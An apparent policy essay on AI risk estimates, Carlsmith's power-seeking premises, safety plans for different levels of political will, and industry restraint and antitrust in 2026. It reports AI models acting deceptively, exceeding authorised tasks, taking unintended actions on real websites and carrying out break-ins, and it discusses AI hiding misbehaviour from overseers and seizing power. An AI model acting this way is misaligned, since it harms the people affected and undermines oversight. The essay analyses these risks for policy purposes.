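Officials in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels seldom lose interest at the same time, but if they all do, the developer mostly faces costs. Suppose it expects to pay $30 million in damages and $10 million for insurance and paperwork, and to lose $60 million in contracts with cautious customers. That $100 million total is about a week of the agent's sales. A three-month delay would cost $1.25 billion in sales, more than twelve times as much. In this example, restraints that only make a release more expensive are therefore much weaker than restraints that delay it, and most of the delays disappear when officials stop caring.

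### How weak restraints change an estimate of danger

Estimates of the danger from AI usually include a guess about how well people will respond to early failures. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made that guess explicit. He divided the argument that AI could permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows how his figures might change if restraints were weaker than he expected.

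| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | With weaker restraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 40% |
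| 4. Some released systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, and the altered ones to about 8%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

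0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

The fourth premise depends on restraints because Carlsmith doubts it partly because he thinks people would react to earlier, smaller failures, and regulation and market pressure would make companies avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The fifth depends on what he calls correction, which would stop a failure that has already done great damage from going further. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislators pass laws and governments reach international agreements. Both kinds of response are less likely if officials are indifferent. Carlsmith also mentions regulation and liability under the third premise, since they make a doubtful system less attractive to release. Raising that premise from 40% to 45% as well would bring the total to about 9%.

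The altered inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured how much a weak restraint adds to the probability of either premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so a rise from 5% to 8% is well within his uncertainty. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The ratio between the two results is more informative than either number, because weaker restraints multiply the risk by about 1.5 whatever probabilities are assigned to the first three premises. Companies now sell agents that carry out long plans, and the best models outperform experts at some scientific and hacking tasks, so a reader might treat the first two premises as already true. The risk would then be about 10% with Carlsmith's other figures and about 15% with weaker restraints. People who are more certain that dangerous systems are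 coming should therefore care more about whether restraints will hold.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will each one needs.

- Plan A needs governments willing to make a strong international agreement, which would allow years of slower development and a great deal of safety work.
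- Plan B needs an American government that makes buying time for its own developers a national security priority, without an agreement with rivals.
- Plan C needs only a leading developer willing to spend much of its lead over competitors on safety.
- Plan D assumes that even the leading developer is mostly unwilling, but that a small group of its staff can get some computing power and attention for safety measures.

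The plans require different work. Under Plan A, someone has to work out how countries could check each other's data centers. Under Plan D, the most useful thing may be a monitoring tool that takes so little time and money that a hurried manager won't object to it. Events in late 2026 fit somewhere between Plans C and D, since the leading developers have given up weeks of progress for safety but not most of their lead.

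People prefer to work on the plan they hope will happen. A rough calculation can correct for this. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 20% chance of strong political will. A project that reduces the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, but only if the will exists, has an expected reduction of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. A project that reduces it by 1 point, but only if the will is missing, has an expected reduction of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points. The project with the smaller effect is therefore the better choice, unless the chance of strong will is above 25%.

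*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends considering several possible futures and looking for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. It points to a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who considered four scenarios and preferred one called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to halt frontier development and then use them. But a plan with fewer conditions can still be less likely to succeed. A plan with three independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a 73% chance of success, compared with 30% for a plan whose only condition is 30% likely. An international halt depends heavily on one condition, political will, which may be missing.

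### Where to put the effort

Someone who can't count on regulation has at least five reasonable choices.

| Strategy | What it needs from government | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread effort over restraints that fail for different reasons | Support from at least one government | One bill or court case threatens most of them |
| Draft laws now for the next opening | A majority for a few months | A serious incident passes without a vote on the draft |
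| Seek company commitments and agreements | Nothing for commitments, legal protection for some agreements | Companies weaken a promise just before it would cost them something |
| Make safe systems cheaper to build | Nothing, though research money helps | Safeguards get cheaper and developers still leave them out |
| Strengthen society's defences | Money to repair public systems | Agents exploit new flaws faster than defenders fix them |

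Spreading effort across different kinds of restraint reduces the risk that one cause will make them all fail, so work on European law or private contracts adds more protection than another state bill would. But effort can be spread too thinly, because most restraints do nothing below a certain size. Five testing offices with two engineers each may be unable to test any frontier agent, whereas one office with ten might manage it.

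Drafting laws early takes little effort, and it has worked before. Congress had been considering a stronger food and drug law since 1933 without passing it. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and the law passed in June 1938. The bill got enough votes because of the disaster, but writing a whole law from nothing would have taken much longer.

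AI may not produce such a clear warning in time. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways people notice, but gives several reasons not to rely on this. Developers may train away the visible behaviour without removing its cause. More capable systems will be better at judging what they can get away with, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Some companies will go ahead even when everyone understands the problem.

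Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the Congress elected in November wants AI regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto it. He sees this as a chance for modest rules that address the main concerns. Supporters of stronger restraint could prepare one draft with measures this president might sign, such as incident reporting that covers internal testing, and another that includes a power to stop releases, for use after a disaster or under another president.

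Making safe AI systems cheaper helps even if governments never act. Researchers call the extra money or lost capability that safety requires an "alignment tax". Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $200 million a year and saves it $50 million in expected damages and lost customers. The developer won't buy it. If researchers cut the cost to $30 million, the system becomes profitable even without regulation. Cheaper safeguards could also persuade a company to release an agent it would otherwise have withheld, which would offset some of the safety gain. Some safety measures, such as waiting, can't get much cheaper.

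Stronger defences protect against agents from any source, including foreign developers and people who have copied a model. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without help from a regulator. Carlsmith argues that whether an AI system succeeds in seizing power depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own abilities, and that defenders will have AI too. But defence only works if hospitals, water companies and small firms install security fixes, and many are slow to do so even when the fixes are free. Better network security also does not stop an agent that persuades or pays people to help it.

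### What companies did in 2026

Several developers restrained themselves in 2026 at some cost. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. It had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to shelve it.

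This is the best evidence that a company will give up a release over safety, but the circumstances weaken it. OpenAI was already facing investigations and lawsuits over its agents' break-ins. The day after the Reuters story, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

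Anthropic disclosed in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This decision matters because most laws apply least to testing. But Anthropic could restore access without asking anyone, and outsiders might not find out.

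In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law under which developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

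In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
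| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is somewhat of an underestimate. He values the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of Amodei's approach to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85.

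Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could restrain companies in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers, and it doesn't depend on government. But it works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too, and considers Anthropic's own safety practices far from adequate.

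Many industry staff evidently don't think companies can do this alone. More than 1,100 of them signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to back international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported that OpenAI suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days that companies could easily game that measure.

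### Do these proposals serve incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and that Sacks expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

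He has a point about thresholds, because a fixed number of operations covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small firms. A $20 million safety programme would take 0.04% of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 20% if it earns $100 million. Legislators can largely solve this by adding a revenue threshold, as California, New York and Illinois did for the heaviest duties in their laws.

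The charge is less convincing against a waiting period that stops companies using their newest model for research, because this most disadvantages the company with the best model and gives its rivals time to catch up. A rule that fixed every company's rate of progress would instead protect the leader's position. A proposal's details are therefore a better guide to whom it serves than its author's motives. It also helps if a company accepts a rule before its rivals have to, which Anthropic has done only on a small scale.

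### Agreements between companies and antitrust law

Sacks told Amodei in September that developers should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Each company can slow down alone, but a simple example shows why it might not.

Suppose two rival companies could each delay a release by three months for more testing. If both wait, each gains $500 million because a disaster that would hurt them both becomes less likely. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion and the other gains $1 billion. If neither waits, neither gains anything. Each company earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does, so both release and neither gets the $500 million.

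An agreement could change this if breaking it cost more than $500 million, since a company that expected its rival to keep the agreement would then do better by keeping it too. A promise without a penalty does little. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, so evaluators inside the companies matter because they could notice breaches that outsiders miss.

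One such promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

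A binding agreement between companies would run into antitrust law, which lets winning plaintiffs collect three times their losses. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Subscribers who sued four AI developers in September over an alleged slowdown agreement can rely on that decision.

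Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to delay a dangerous product, because companies can use the same kind of agreement to delay an expensive safeguard. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

Companies can usually share information about incidents, develop common tests and lobby together for a law with fairly little legal risk, as long as each one still decides for itself when to release. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. That support could take several forms, some more durable than others.

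- The Justice Department can issue a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge an agreement. This is quick, but the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue.
- Congress can pass an exemption. Saunders noted in September that it had already written the antitrust bill developers wanted, while House leaders scheduled a vote on who pays for data centers' electricity connections.
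- A state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law if it clearly chooses to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the companies. California could try this without the president's help, but would need officials able to judge whether a delay was justified.

Any antitrust exemption should cover only named safety measures, such as a waiting period, and exclude prices and wages. It should also require the companies to publish the agreement. Even then, developers who didn't sign, including those in China, would remain free to release models.

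### The case against working around the state

Planning on the assumption that government will be indifferent may help to make it so. Anton Leicht argues in The Dispatch that private oversight leaves officials uninformed. His argument applies to most of these strategies, and events in 2026 give it some support. Voluntary restraint gave politicians who didn't want to legislate a respectable reason not to. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett wanted the private sector to run any slowdown, according to Saunders. After the companies signed the accord, Sacks praised them for accepting responsibility.

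They might not have legislated anyway, so the size of the effect matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Congress passes a strong law, which would prevent 60% of harmful releases. With no private substitutes, that prevents 24% on average. Now suppose private substitutes prevent 15% whenever there is no such law, but reduce the chance of the law to 30%. The average becomes:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15% = 28.5%

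The substitutes are still worth having unless they reduce the chance of a law from 40% to below 20%. Private work can also make a law more likely by training people whom a future agency could hire and producing tests it could adopt.

Designers can limit the damage by making private schemes support government oversight. An evaluator could send its findings to state and federal officials as well as the company. A scheme should also avoid giving developers legal immunity in return for joining. Amodei takes a similar view of legislation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from liability, and that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

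The most dangerous case is also easy to miss in averages. Leicht points out that some developers believe their next model will transform history, which leaves them little reason to fear a lawsuit. Such a company can do without insurance, ignore standards and accept the loss of cautious customers. He compares relying on private oversight to trusting the credit rating agencies before 2008, which gave good ratings to risky loans and faced serious scrutiny only after the crash.

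Only a state can make such a company stop, by enforcing an order against its staff and data centers. Even the nonprofits asking a San Francisco judge to freeze development are asking the state to use this power. A government can misuse it, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. Lifland expects decisions to be bitterly contested because nobody can yet measure these risks well, but he would still rather let the government block releases than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.
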